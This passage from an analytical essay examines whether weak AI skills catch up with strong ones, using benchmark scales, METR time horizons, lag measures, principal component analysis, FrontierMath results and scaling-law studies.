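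Combining many benchmarks does not remove the problem. Epoch's index of model ability assumes that a model's score on any test depends on the difference between the model's capability and the test's difficulty, through the same S-shaped curve. On that curve, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit, and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. Lewis points out that the curve therefore sets the size of a unit, and that other curves fit the data about as well, though he thinks the choice of curve alone changes only the details. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, found that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had felt the opposite. Its data on the older models were sparse, but on Lewis's view there may be no correct answer to which step was larger. A commenter on his essay says that basically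 everyone who works on these metrics agrees with him.

Lewis thinks people can often tell that one gap is much larger than another even without a proper unit, and that a large enough change in a model's profile would show up on any reasonable scale. He advises asking about specific things we care about, in whatever units those come in. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* moves toward this by adding human baselines to the framework, because a score of 2.54 means little by itself. Whether a model has passed a given group of people depends only on their order, so changing the scale doesn't change the answer.

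He also questions the idea of jaggedness itself, since the human profile is only the default frame of reference. A bat studying humans would report that they have astonishing vision but atrocious biosonar. That is a fair point about intelligence, but the human profile is the right reference for counting workers, because employers designed the jobs for people.

### Two skills measured in hours

Time looks like a better unit, because an hour is the same length everywhere on the scale and people can time themselves at almost any kind of work. METR, a research group that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to do it.

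Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. Lewis shows that if capability is proportional to the time horizon, that one update added more capability than the whole history of computing before it. Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, in which case each doubling of the horizon is a roughly equal step. On that scale the update was worth about 1.3 doublings, which sounds more reasonable. Whether two skills are converging can therefore depend on whether the horizon is measured in minutes or in doublings.

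Suppose a model's time horizon is 100 minutes for its strong skill and 1 minute for its weak skill. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated a gap of about this size between software or reasoning tasks and visual computer use. If both horizons double every four months, the weak skill needs log₂(100) = 6.64 doublings, or about 27 months, to reach the strong skill's present level. The last row of the table shows what happens if the weak skill's horizon doubles every three months instead.

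| | Strong skill | Weak skill | Difference | Ratio | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 min | 1 min | 99 min | 100 | 27 months |
| After 27 months, both doubling every 4 months | 10,000 min | 100 min | 9,900 min | 100 | 27 months |
| After 27 months, weak skill doubling every 3 months | 10,000 min | 464 min | 9,536 min | 22 | 18 months |

In the middle row the ratio hasn't changed, but the difference has grown a hundredfold. A plot in minutes will show the strong skill pulling away, while a plot in doublings will show two parallel lines. In the last row the weak skill is growing proportionally faster, but the difference in minutes is still about 96 times what it was.

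Suppose that a job consists of tasks that take a person one working day, or 480 minutes. If both skills double every four months, the weak one reaches that length in about three years. The copy can then succeed at the tasks about half the time, though the ratio between its skills is still 100-fold. A forecaster who waited for the profile to narrow would miss this improvement. If the weak skill instead doubles every three months, the two horizons meet after about 80 months, at around 190 years of work without a break.

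Measured time horizons have a ceiling too. In May 2026, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. In the example where the time horizons for both skills double every four months, the strong skill passes 16 hours after 13 months and the weak one after 40. If a researcher recorded every longer horizon as 16 hours, the ratio between the two would appear to fall from 100 down to 1 over those 27 months, even though both horizons kept doubling at the same rate.

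### Measuring the gap in years

The last column of the table shows how long ago the strong skill was where the weak one is now, which avoids some of these problems. Sicherl (1999), in *A New Perspective in Comparative Analysis of Information Society Indicators*, proposed this measure for comparing countries and called it time distance. His main example was the number of internet hosts per person in Finland and Slovenia. In 1996 Finland had 8.8 times as many as Slovenia, and on the trend of the following years the ratio would fall to 6.6 by 2000. Slovenia would be catching up by that ratio, but its growth had slowed so much that its lag would grow from just under three years to six over the same period.

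A lag compares the dates on which two skills reached the same level, so it stays the same if the scale is stretched or compressed, or if minutes are swapped for doublings. That answers much of Lewis's objection. A lag is also close to what a forecaster wants to know. METR found that computer use had a time horizon around 50 times shorter than the other domains, which sounds hopeless, but was only about two years behind them.

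The measure still needs a common yardstick for the two skills, such as human working time, and a record that goes back far enough to show when the strong skill was at the weak one's level. It also doesn't distinguish a weak skill catching up from both skills growing faster. As Sicherl notes, faster growth shortens a lag, all else being equal. If both skills in the example had always doubled every two months, the same 100-fold ratio would be a lag of only 13 months. Faster AI progress in general could therefore shorten every lag without any weak skill gaining on a strong one. A lag also describes the past, so earlier figures would not have predicted a stall in the weak skill, though the stall would become visible as the lag grew by a month every month.

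### Which weaknesses get a test

All of these measures depend on which tests exist, and researchers often build a test because models do badly at what it measures. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GAIA, a set of questions that are conceptually simple for people and hard for AI. When it came out in 2023, people scored 92% and GPT-4 with plug-ins scored 15%. A test like this adds a weak skill to the profile as soon as it appears. That skill is then likely to catch up, since a score near the bottom has little room to fall. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes such a rise as the usual life cycle of a test. The best accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, was 6.2% at its release in 2021 and later reached 94.8%.

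Developers then stop reporting scores on solved tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MATH-500 or on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, although both tests were once standard. Developers may leave out a test for other reasons, such as cost. Epoch's staff had a good reason to drop basic chart-making from their own test, but the models' average now excludes a task that one model does well.

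New tests can also favour models' strong skills. Lewis notes that many benchmarks from 2024 onwards cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of that year's new reasoning models. These benchmarks also separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. The change of tests could explain part of the 2024 speed-up in Epoch's index. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, since the same pattern would appear if the models had really improved faster.

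METR warns that benchmarks may overstate how fast weak skills improve in real work, because benchmarks are easy to score and train on and may mainly cover areas where people expected progress soon. The benchmarks METR studied hardly test the skills that matter most in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Only one of METR's domains, visual computer use, had a short time horizon, so METR could not say whether weak domains in general catch up or stagnate.

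## Whether different skills rise together

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, even when they seem to test unrelated skills. When Google released Gemini 3, it published a table in which the model led on 19 benchmarks. We would expect such tables if Aschenbrenner is right that skills improve together. But it is much easier to show that the same models are ahead at most things than that their skills are improving at the same rate, and a model's skills even out only if the weak ones improve faster.

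### The general factor

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI researcher Greg Burnham used principal component analysis to look for a general factor in models' benchmark scores. The method starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. It finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, which is called the first component. Each later component is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones. With 30 unrelated benchmarks, each component would capture only about 3% of the variation, or somewhat more by chance. If all 30 measured the same ability, the first component would capture nearly all of it.

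Burnham found that the first principal component captures about half of the variation in models' benchmark scores. All its weights are positive, and most are similar. Among the dozen benchmarks that matter most, the weights range from 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4. A model therefore scores high on this component by being good at science, programming, common sense and computer-aided design, and Burnham calls it "general capability".

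The second component is much smaller than the first and barely distinguishable from what random data would produce. It gives positive weights to benchmarks where a model operates software or works through a long task, and negative weights to benchmarks of video and visual physics and to FrontierMath Tier 4. A colleague of Burnham's recognized the pattern as Claude's. The five models with the highest values were all Anthropic's, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's. The remaining components were consistent with noise.

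About half of the variation is general, a little of it depends on who built the model, and the rest has no clear pattern. The true general share could be higher, because noise lowers the estimate. It could also be lower, because Burnham had to fill in missing scores using the five most similar models, which may make the table look more orderly than it is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used another method and also found that one number per model explained much of the variation, averaging 71% on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. Some of its prediction errors had the same pattern as Burnham's second component. Several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on an image-based one, while Gemini models did the reverse.

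This difference between developers has lasted in software but perhaps not in mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), almost every generation of Claude has been better at software than its general score would predict. Earlier Claude models were also worse at mathematics, but Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores. On FrontierMath Tier 4, one of the benchmarks where Claude had been weak, Claude Fable 5 scores 87.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scores 83.0%, according to the results OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra.

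### Why a high correlation says little about pace

Epoch AI has also compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Across about 15 benchmarks, where every pair had at least five models in common, the median correlation was 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A coding test therefore predicts the ranking on a mathematics test almost as well as another mathematics test does.

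These figures would be lower if all the models were the same age. Suppose we test nine models, three each from 2021, 2023 and 2025, on mathematics and computer use. Every newer model beats every older one on both tests, but within each year the models rank in opposite order on the two tests. The correlation is −1 within each year but 0.80 across all nine models. That is higher than Epoch's median, even though a buyer choosing among the 2025 models would face a complete trade-off between the two skills.

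In its newsletter, Epoch AI says that wide date ranges help explain the high correlations for METR's time horizons and FrontierMath, on which current models do differ. The time horizons run from a version of GPT-2, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Epoch contrasts this with Fiction.liveBench, which covers only models released since December 2024, so some of them could rank differently there than on other benchmarks.

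Even a perfect correlation would not show that two skills improve at the same rate. Suppose four successive models have time horizons of 10, 20, 40 and 80 minutes in programming and 10, 11, 12 and 13 minutes in planning. The models rank in the same order on both skills, so the rank correlation is 1, but the time horizon grew eightfold in programming and by only 30% in planning. Rank correlations use only the order of the models, so they avoid Lewis's objection that capability has no proper unit, but they also can't show how far apart the models are.

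The general factor has a similar limit. Principal component analysis measures how models differ from the average model, so it can't distinguish a benchmark on which every model is far worse than people from one on which every model is far better. All the models could share a serious weakness that doesn't show up in any component.

### One ability or many kinds of work

Burnham offers two explanations for the general factor. In his "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability, which improves everything. In his "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. The abilities still rise together because customers want a model that can do many things, so developers work on all of them at once.

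AI skills have seemed to rise separately in some periods and together in others. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Later, language models trained only to predict the next word of barely filtered web text overtook specialised systems on one language task after another.

Newer models do better on nearly every benchmark, which could be because their general ability improved or because developers trained each skill separately. Benchmark scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, so we would have to test the models on a skill they hadn't been trained on.

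Burnham suggests doing this with models by building a benchmark of something unusual and checking whether the general factor predicts the scores. But outsiders don't know what was in a model's training data, so they can't be sure what is unusual for it. He also suspects that benchmarks attract attention when the top models do badly on them, which would make the well-known benchmarks a biased sample. Fable 5.2's success at controlling robots is close to the right kind of test, since Anthropic reports gains even on tasks it did not explicitly train the model to do. That success fits the deep world well, but estimating how often skills transfer would take many such tests, including published failures.

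Burnham sees the differences between Claude and other models as a bit of evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and runs programs over many steps, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. They have recently improved at mathematics, but this doesn't settle much, since Anthropic may have started to work on the subject or the models may have become better in general. He finds stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries, which they would have less reason to buy if general training were enough. He admits that this data might also improve many other skills.

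In the contingent world, Burnham writes, "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for", so skills that are still weak won't improve by themselves. He thinks developers could keep paying for a long time, and capabilities would then continue to improve quite generally, but only while growth and investment last. Anyone forecasting that every weak skill will improve would therefore also have to forecast AI companies' revenue.

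### Rates of progress in different domains

METR's comparison of time horizons, from July 2025, is more useful here because it estimates how fast each skill improves. Thomas Kwa and colleagues used nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many frontier models and for which they could estimate how long each task takes a person. For each model, they fitted a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and used it to estimate the model's time horizon. Where they had only a model's overall score, they assumed that each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, the typical figure in METR's own software tasks.

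Models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, mathematics contests and programming, and these were doubling every two to six months. Time horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter on OSWorld, where a model works from images of the screen, and on WebArena, where it gets the underlying code of web pages. They were doubling at a similar rate, so the ratio between computer use and the other skills was staying roughly the same.

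Driving improved the most slowly. METR measured how far Tesla's self-driving software could go before a person had to take over, and found that this distance doubled about every 20 months. In that time, a skill that doubles every four months becomes 32 times as good, so driving would fall behind it by a factor of 16. This comparison may understate progress in driving. METR thinks Tesla's competitor Waymo is probably far ahead, but Waymo doesn't publish the data METR would need.

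METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. Its results therefore suggest that all the skills improve, but at different rates, and they include no clear case of a weak skill catching up. All the numbers are rough, though. Kwa estimated the length of the problems in one mathematics benchmark by timing himself on 28 of them, 24 of which he got right. He based the figures for a programming benchmark on how long similar problems had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews. In some domains the method did not work at all. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes, so a video's length is a poor measure of how hard it is.

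METR has not repeated the comparison. On its page of current measurements in May 2026, METR still referred readers to the 2025 study for other domains and predicted that time horizons across all economically valuable tasks would range over several orders of magnitude. A new comparison would be harder because the tests in the strong domains have become too easy for the models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons in cybersecurity, but according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it has to limit how much text a model can process on each task. Without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon.

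Computer use has improved since 2025. The OSWorld paper reported inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failures it examined, and METR thought this might partly explain the short time horizons on computer-use tasks, though perhaps not on WebArena. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right button or menu on a screen, OpenAI reports 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On OSWorld 2.0, the successor to the benchmark METR used, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%. That score includes partial credit and comes from different tasks, so we can't use it to determine whether the gap in time horizons has closed.

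OpenAI's results show how unevenly skills can improve from one release to the next. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on every capability benchmark for which OpenAI reports both scores. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's score and a perfect score GPT-6 Astra closed.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Share of missing points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% | 86% |
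| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing) | 22.4% | 64.6% | 54% |
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 18.1% | 41.4% | 28% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) | 65.7% | 72.6% | 20% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% | 5% |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9% | 60.3% | 1% |

Some of the differences must come from the benchmarks, since the last points may be harder to get on one than on another, or impossible if the answer key has mistakes. OpenAI also chose which results to publish. Still, a range from 1% to 86% is hard to reconcile with a single ability that raises all scores at a similar rate. Software engineering and scientific computing are related skills, yet the score for one barely changed while the score for the other nearly tripled.

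### FrontierMath as a measure of fast progress

Advanced mathematics is one skill that has improved quickly. A typical problem in Epoch's FrontierMath Tier 4 takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. When Epoch launched the benchmark in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. GPT-5 Pro later set a record of 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 19%. In 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. That September GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems (97.6%).

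The early and late scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a revision in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. If the old version never gave credit for right answers to those 19 problems, no model could have scored above 62% on it, and GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 38% would mean it solved about 60% of the sound problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch had also raised the limit on how much text a model could use per problem tenfold in November 2025. The rise was therefore probably smoother than the scores suggest, with a smaller jump in mid-2026, but corrections to the test cannot account for most of it.

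Memorised answers are not a likely explanation either. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4, along with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had kept from OpenAI. Memorisation would produce the opposite pattern, though with so few problems the difference could be chance.

FrontierMath Tier 4 can no longer measure how fast models are improving at mathematics, so Epoch has moved on to a harder test. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) selected 68 problems that were still open in August 2026 and asked five AI systems to prove or disprove each one in a form a computer can check. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. Switching tests now would move mathematics from the top of the profile to near the bottom without any change in the model.

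If weak skills were improving as fast as mathematics, we would expect some of them to go from near-zero to near-perfect scores in little more than a year. At least one has come close, while others have barely improved. On ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games, OpenAI reports 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and ARC Prize measured GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% in the less favourable of its two setups.

### Ten abilities in two models

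*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI models with a well-educated adult on ten broad abilities. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. Each ability is worth up to ten points, so a model that matched the adult on all ten would score 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%.

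| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |

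GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on every skill measured, but the gains ranged from zero to seven points. On-the-spot reasoning, the ability to solve problems that learned routines don't cover, rose from zero to most of the maximum score. Long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information, stayed at zero.

Whether the weak abilities caught up depends on how we measure it. GPT-4's five weakest abilities averaged 0.4 points and its five strongest averaged 5. In GPT-5 the same two groups averaged 4.2 and 7.2, so the gap shrank from 4.6 points to 3. But the standard deviation across all ten abilities rose from 2.7 to 3.1, because reasoning and hearing joined the strong abilities while memory storage stayed behind, and reading and mathematics reached the maximum. The weak group gained 40% of the points it had been missing in GPT-4 and the strong group gained 44%, which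 looks like parallel progress.

That gives some support to the idea that the unevenness moves, but two models are very few, and a score of ten doesn't show any progress beyond the level of an educated adult. Part of the gain also came from adding a new kind of input, which is different from improving a weak skill. GPT-4 could not have scored much for hearing because OpenAI had not built it to take in sound. In August 2026 the project's page still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so Hendrycks and colleagues' profile doesn't cover the models that mastered FrontierMath.

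The total is a simple sum, so full marks in mathematics can make up for a zero in memory, though an employer might not accept that trade-off. Hendrycks and colleagues say they measure cognitive abilities and do not directly predict automation.

### Four skills and nine groups of people

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which had earlier put human baselines on Epoch's scale, found that a single scale could not describe both people and AI models. Most people get nearly everything right on abstract puzzles and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions. Many AI models do the opposite. With only one number per test-taker, whoever ranks higher on the puzzles must also rank higher on the science.

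In September 2026 the lab therefore published a statistical model in which every test-taker, whether an AI model or a group of people, has four abilities, *θ₁* to *θ₄*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *d* and four weights, *w₁* to *w₄*, that state how much it depends on each ability. If *g* is the score that guessing would earn and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, the expected score is

score = g + (1 − g) × σ(w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃ + w₄θ₄ − d)

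The lab identified the four abilities by fitting the formula to the scores, then named each one after the benchmarks that depend almost exclusively on it. The comparison includes nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts.

At the end of August 2026, the best AI models scored above every human group on the axis for scientific knowledge and reasoning. On one set of science questions, experts in the relevant field score 81%, and the best AI model scored about 95%. The lab cautions that AI models have been ahead on this axis since 2023, which suggests that it measures broad recall more than the ability to do science. On the axis for agentic capabilities, which includes software engineering and freelance projects, the best AI models had just about reached the level of skilled generalists, who are capable people without specialist knowledge of the task. On fluid intelligence,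 which the lab measures with abstract puzzles, they were probably above average people but below experts, and the lab projects that they will pass the remaining groups in 2027 and 2028.

People appear to score higher than AI models on the fourth axis, which covers older question-answering benchmarks. That lead means very little, because the AI scores come from models of mid-2024 or earlier, and nobody has run the benchmarks that define this axis on a current frontier model.

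The lab predicted held-out scores far more accurately with four abilities than with one. This is good evidence that a single factor is not enough once the data include people, even if it works fairly well for comparing AI models with each other. The exact positions on the four axes are much less certain, because only 6% of the table of test-takers and benchmarks is filled in, and the average test-taker has about six scores. With so little data, repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of axes until the lab added two assumptions. One is that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything. The other is that each new release in a family of AI models probably improves on the last in all four abilities, though the data can override this. The second assumption partly builds in the idea that an AI model's skills rise together, so the four-axis model is weak evidence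 that they do.

The assumption about experts matters most for fluid intelligence. None of the human scores on the three puzzle benchmarks that define this axis come from experts in a field, so experts' lead over AI models on it depends on the assumption and on experts' scores on other benchmarks. The highest individual baseline on ARC-AGI-1, one of the three, is 98%, from science and engineering graduates. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released after the lab's calculation, scored 98.5%.

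The human data is even less complete for agentic capabilities, because the lab has no human scores for the three benchmarks that define the axis. In four of ten runs, the calculation placed the human groups differently, mainly lower on this axis. In those runs, the best AI models are close to passing every human group at agentic work but are still behind average people on fluid intelligence. Both placements fit the scores equally well.

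The formula also adds the four abilities together, so an AI model's outstanding scientific knowledge can make up for poor performance on long tasks. Many jobs don't allow this. A laboratory manager who knows all the chemistry but forgets to order supplies can't run the experiments. The lab tried a version of the formula in which a benchmark requires every ability at once, but the calculation never reached a stable answer, and a compromise between the two versions predicted the scores less well. Perhaps most benchmarks do let a strong skill make up for a weak one, since their makers tend to test one thing at a time, or there may be too few scores to tell.

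## Whether scale itself lifts the weak skills

The best evidence on the effect of scale comes from families of models trained the same way at several sizes, because successive releases change the data and methods as well as the scale.

### Models trained alike

The cleanest experiment of this kind is by Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*. They trained 255 language models of one design, 85 on each of three collections of text, using between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ arithmetic operations per model. They then measured each model's loss, which is lower the more probable the model finds the right answer. Loss usually falls as a power of the computation *F*:

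E(F) = α × F^(−β)

A larger *β* means faster improvement. Dividing the loss on a weak subject by the loss on a strong one gives the gap between them:

G(F) = γ × F^(Δβ), where Δβ = β(strong) − β(weak)

If Δβ is negative, the weak subject is catching up. If it is zero, the ratio between the two stays the same at every scale.

On MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, the weak subjects caught up. For the models trained on one of the collections, loss fell from 2.45 to 1.56 in science and mathematics, and from 3.16 to about 1.61 in the humanities. The humanities loss was thus 29% higher in the smallest models and 3% higher in the largest. That works out at a Δβ of about −0.05, so each tenfold increase in computation cut the ratio by roughly a tenth. (The formula can't be right for long, because at about twice the largest budget the humanities would overtake science and then pull away from it.)

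How far the gap closed depended on the training text. At the largest budget, the humanities were within 5% of science for models trained on a collection rich in academic and legal documents, but 12% behind for models trained on filtered web pages. The models and budgets were the same.

Held and colleagues also tested how well the models predicted written English from different countries, compared with American English. As the models scaled, some varieties caught up, some fell further behind, and for others the gap stayed about the same. Varieties from places with more English speakers online tended to improve faster (a correlation of about 0.82), which suggests that scale helps most where the training data has plenty of examples.

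All of these models are tiny. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives 10²⁴ operations as an example training budget, 10,000 times the largest one here. A Δβ measured on such small models might not hold at that scale.

### Agents in eleven languages

To study larger models, researchers have to use what developers release. Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *OMNILINGUALGAIA2*, tested AI agents on a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar. They machine-translated the tasks from English into ten other languages. One experiment compared four models from the Qwen 3.5 family. The table shows how often each succeeded on a single attempt.

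| Total parameters | Parameters in use at once | English | Ten other languages | Gap in points | Other languages as a share of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion | 3 billion | 17.8% | 9.7% | 8.1 | 55% |
| 122 billion | 10 billion | 19.7% | 12.2% | 7.5 | 62% |
| 27 billion | 27 billion | 27.5% | 17.1% | 10.4 | 62% |
| 397 billion | 17 billion | 31.6% | 18.8% | 12.7 | 60% |

As the models scale, English and the other languages seem to improve in parallel, although Caciolai and colleagues conclude that the gap between them widens. The gap does widen in points, but the last column shows that the other languages kept about the same share of the English score, or gained slightly. The odds of success in English are about twice the odds in the other languages for both the weakest and the strongest of the four models.

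The experiment doesn't isolate size either. Three of the models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each word, while the 27-billion-parameter model uses all of them. That model has the fewest parameters in total and the most in use, yet it comes second, so the scores don't follow the order of either total parameters or parameters in use. Caciolai and colleagues did not train the models, so they could not hold the training data and methods constant as Held and colleagues did.

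The four capabilities ranked in mostly the same order across models. Every model did best at searching for information and worst at handling ambiguous requests. Between the weakest and the strongest model, the score for adapting to changes rose from 5.3% to 17.4%, which took it from about half the score for carrying out instructions to more than four fifths of it, even though that score also rose, from 10.1% to 20.7%. The score for handling ambiguous requests rose from 4.4% to 7.5% and stayed far behind.

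On the same benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B all solved 62% or 63% of the English tasks within three attempts, but they lost 8.8, 11.9 and 12.0 points respectively in the other languages. Since the three are equally good in English, general ability can't explain the difference, and the data each developer used is a likelier cause. Part of the gap between English and the other languages comes from errors in the benchmark itself. In a detailed analysis of Claude Opus 4.7's failures, translation mistakes accounted for about 35% of the gap and grading mistakes for another 10%.

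### Failures that survive in larger models

A few weak skills barely improve with scale. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (Renduchintala and Bhatia, 2026) examines a grammar test in which a model must assign a higher probability to the correct sentence in a pair than to the faulty one. For example, English speakers accept "It was herself that Maria blamed" but not "It was herself that blamed Maria". Guessing would score 50%.

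Meta's Llama 3 models, released in 2024, score well overall, with 83.4% for the version with 8 billion parameters and 84.2% for the one with 70 billion. But the larger version did worse on three of four patterns that models find hard. On the pattern in the example, it scored 49.6%, compared with 55% for the smaller version. Among smaller models trained on the same data, going from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters raised the score on that pattern from 33.7%, well below chance, to 53.6%, which is close to chance and about where the much larger Llama models remained.

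More text of the same kind did no better. When a model with 124 million parameters was trained on 100 times as much web text, one of the four patterns improved a lot, from 20.9% to 57.8%, and the other three hardly changed. These skills are narrow and matter little in practice, and the comparison doesn't include a model from 2026. But it is a clear case of an average improving while some of its parts don't.

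The evidence that knowledge stops improving is much weaker. Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, tested two old model families, OPT and Pythia, at sizes from 70 million to 30 billion parameters. Accuracy on MMLU's mathematics questions stayed at 19% to 20% at every size, although the loss fell by 31%. Accuracy on plain arithmetic rose from 2.4% to 31%.

The questions have four options, so all of the models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, and what Marín calls a ceiling looks more like a floor. Held and colleagues found that MMLU accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as loss falls, barely changing at first and then climbing, and that the layout of a question strongly affects the result. In another experiment in Marín's paper, apparently with only a handful of questions, two of the OPT models scored 44% and 50% on MMLU before any intervention. Marín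 ran the experiments in January 2024 and says that current models are considerably more complex, so we can infer little about frontier models from the result.

Larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones, which researchers call inverse scaling. Held and colleagues cite cases from 2023 and 2024 but describe them as rare exceptions. More recently, *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) found that larger models made fewer factual errors at the start of a long response, but their error rate then rose more steeply as the response went on. The shortfall in knowledge at the start shrank by a factor of up to 7, while the decline within a response grew by a factor of up to 39. A larger model can still be more accurate over the whole answer because it makes fewer errors at the start, but its advantage shrinks as the answer gets longer.

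### Better training at the same scale

Another way to separate the effects of scale and training methods is to hold computation fixed while the methods improve. Zhang and colleagues did this with about 7,000 versions of open models released between 2022 and 2026. For each amount of pre-training computation, they estimated the score that 98% of models fall below, which is roughly the best that developers can achieve with that much computation. They made these estimates using models from one period and checked whether they still held for models from the next.

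Four of the six benchmarks cover broad reasoning puzzles, graduate-level science, multi-step reasoning about stories, and professional knowledge. On these, between 96% and 100% of the newer models scored below the line set by older models, so better methods had added almost nothing that more computation wouldn't have. In mathematics, newer models kept beating the line. They also did so on the sixth benchmark, which tests following instructions, but to a lesser degree.

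This fits Karpathy's view that checkable skills gain most from training. It also suggests that targeted work contributed more to the models' strongest skills than to their weaker ones, which improved mainly with computation. But the periods Zhang and colleagues compared were mostly three months long and ended in March 2025, so they could have missed a slow improvement. They also counted only the computation for pre-training, and developers now use a lot more for reinforcement learning.

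### Why more coverage might not mean even coverage

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans gives a theory of why unevenness could survive any amount of scaling. He places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The right answer follows a random walk along this line, so nearby tasks have similar answers and distant tasks may have very different ones. The AI model has the right answer at points scattered at random, with an average density *λ*. Everywhere else, it estimates the answer by drawing a straight line between the known answers at the nearest points on either side.

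If those points are at *a* and *b*, the expected squared error for a task at *x* between them is

σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at a known point and largest halfway between two of them. Its average over a gap of length *X* is *X*/6. If gaps of 2 and 8 alternate along the line, the average error is 0.33 in the short gaps and 1.33 in the long ones. The average gap is 5, but 80% of tasks fall in a long one, so the gap around a task, averaged across tasks, is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8. Users therefore run into a model's weak areas more often than one would expect from counting those areas.

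Gans represents scaling as an increase in the density of points. If the density doubles, the gaps shrink to 1 and 4, and the average errors to 0.17 and 0.67. Every task becomes more reliable on average, but the error in the long gaps is still four times the error in the short ones. The same holds when the points are random, because the mean and standard deviation of the gap lengths are both 1/λ, so their relative spread is 1 at any density.

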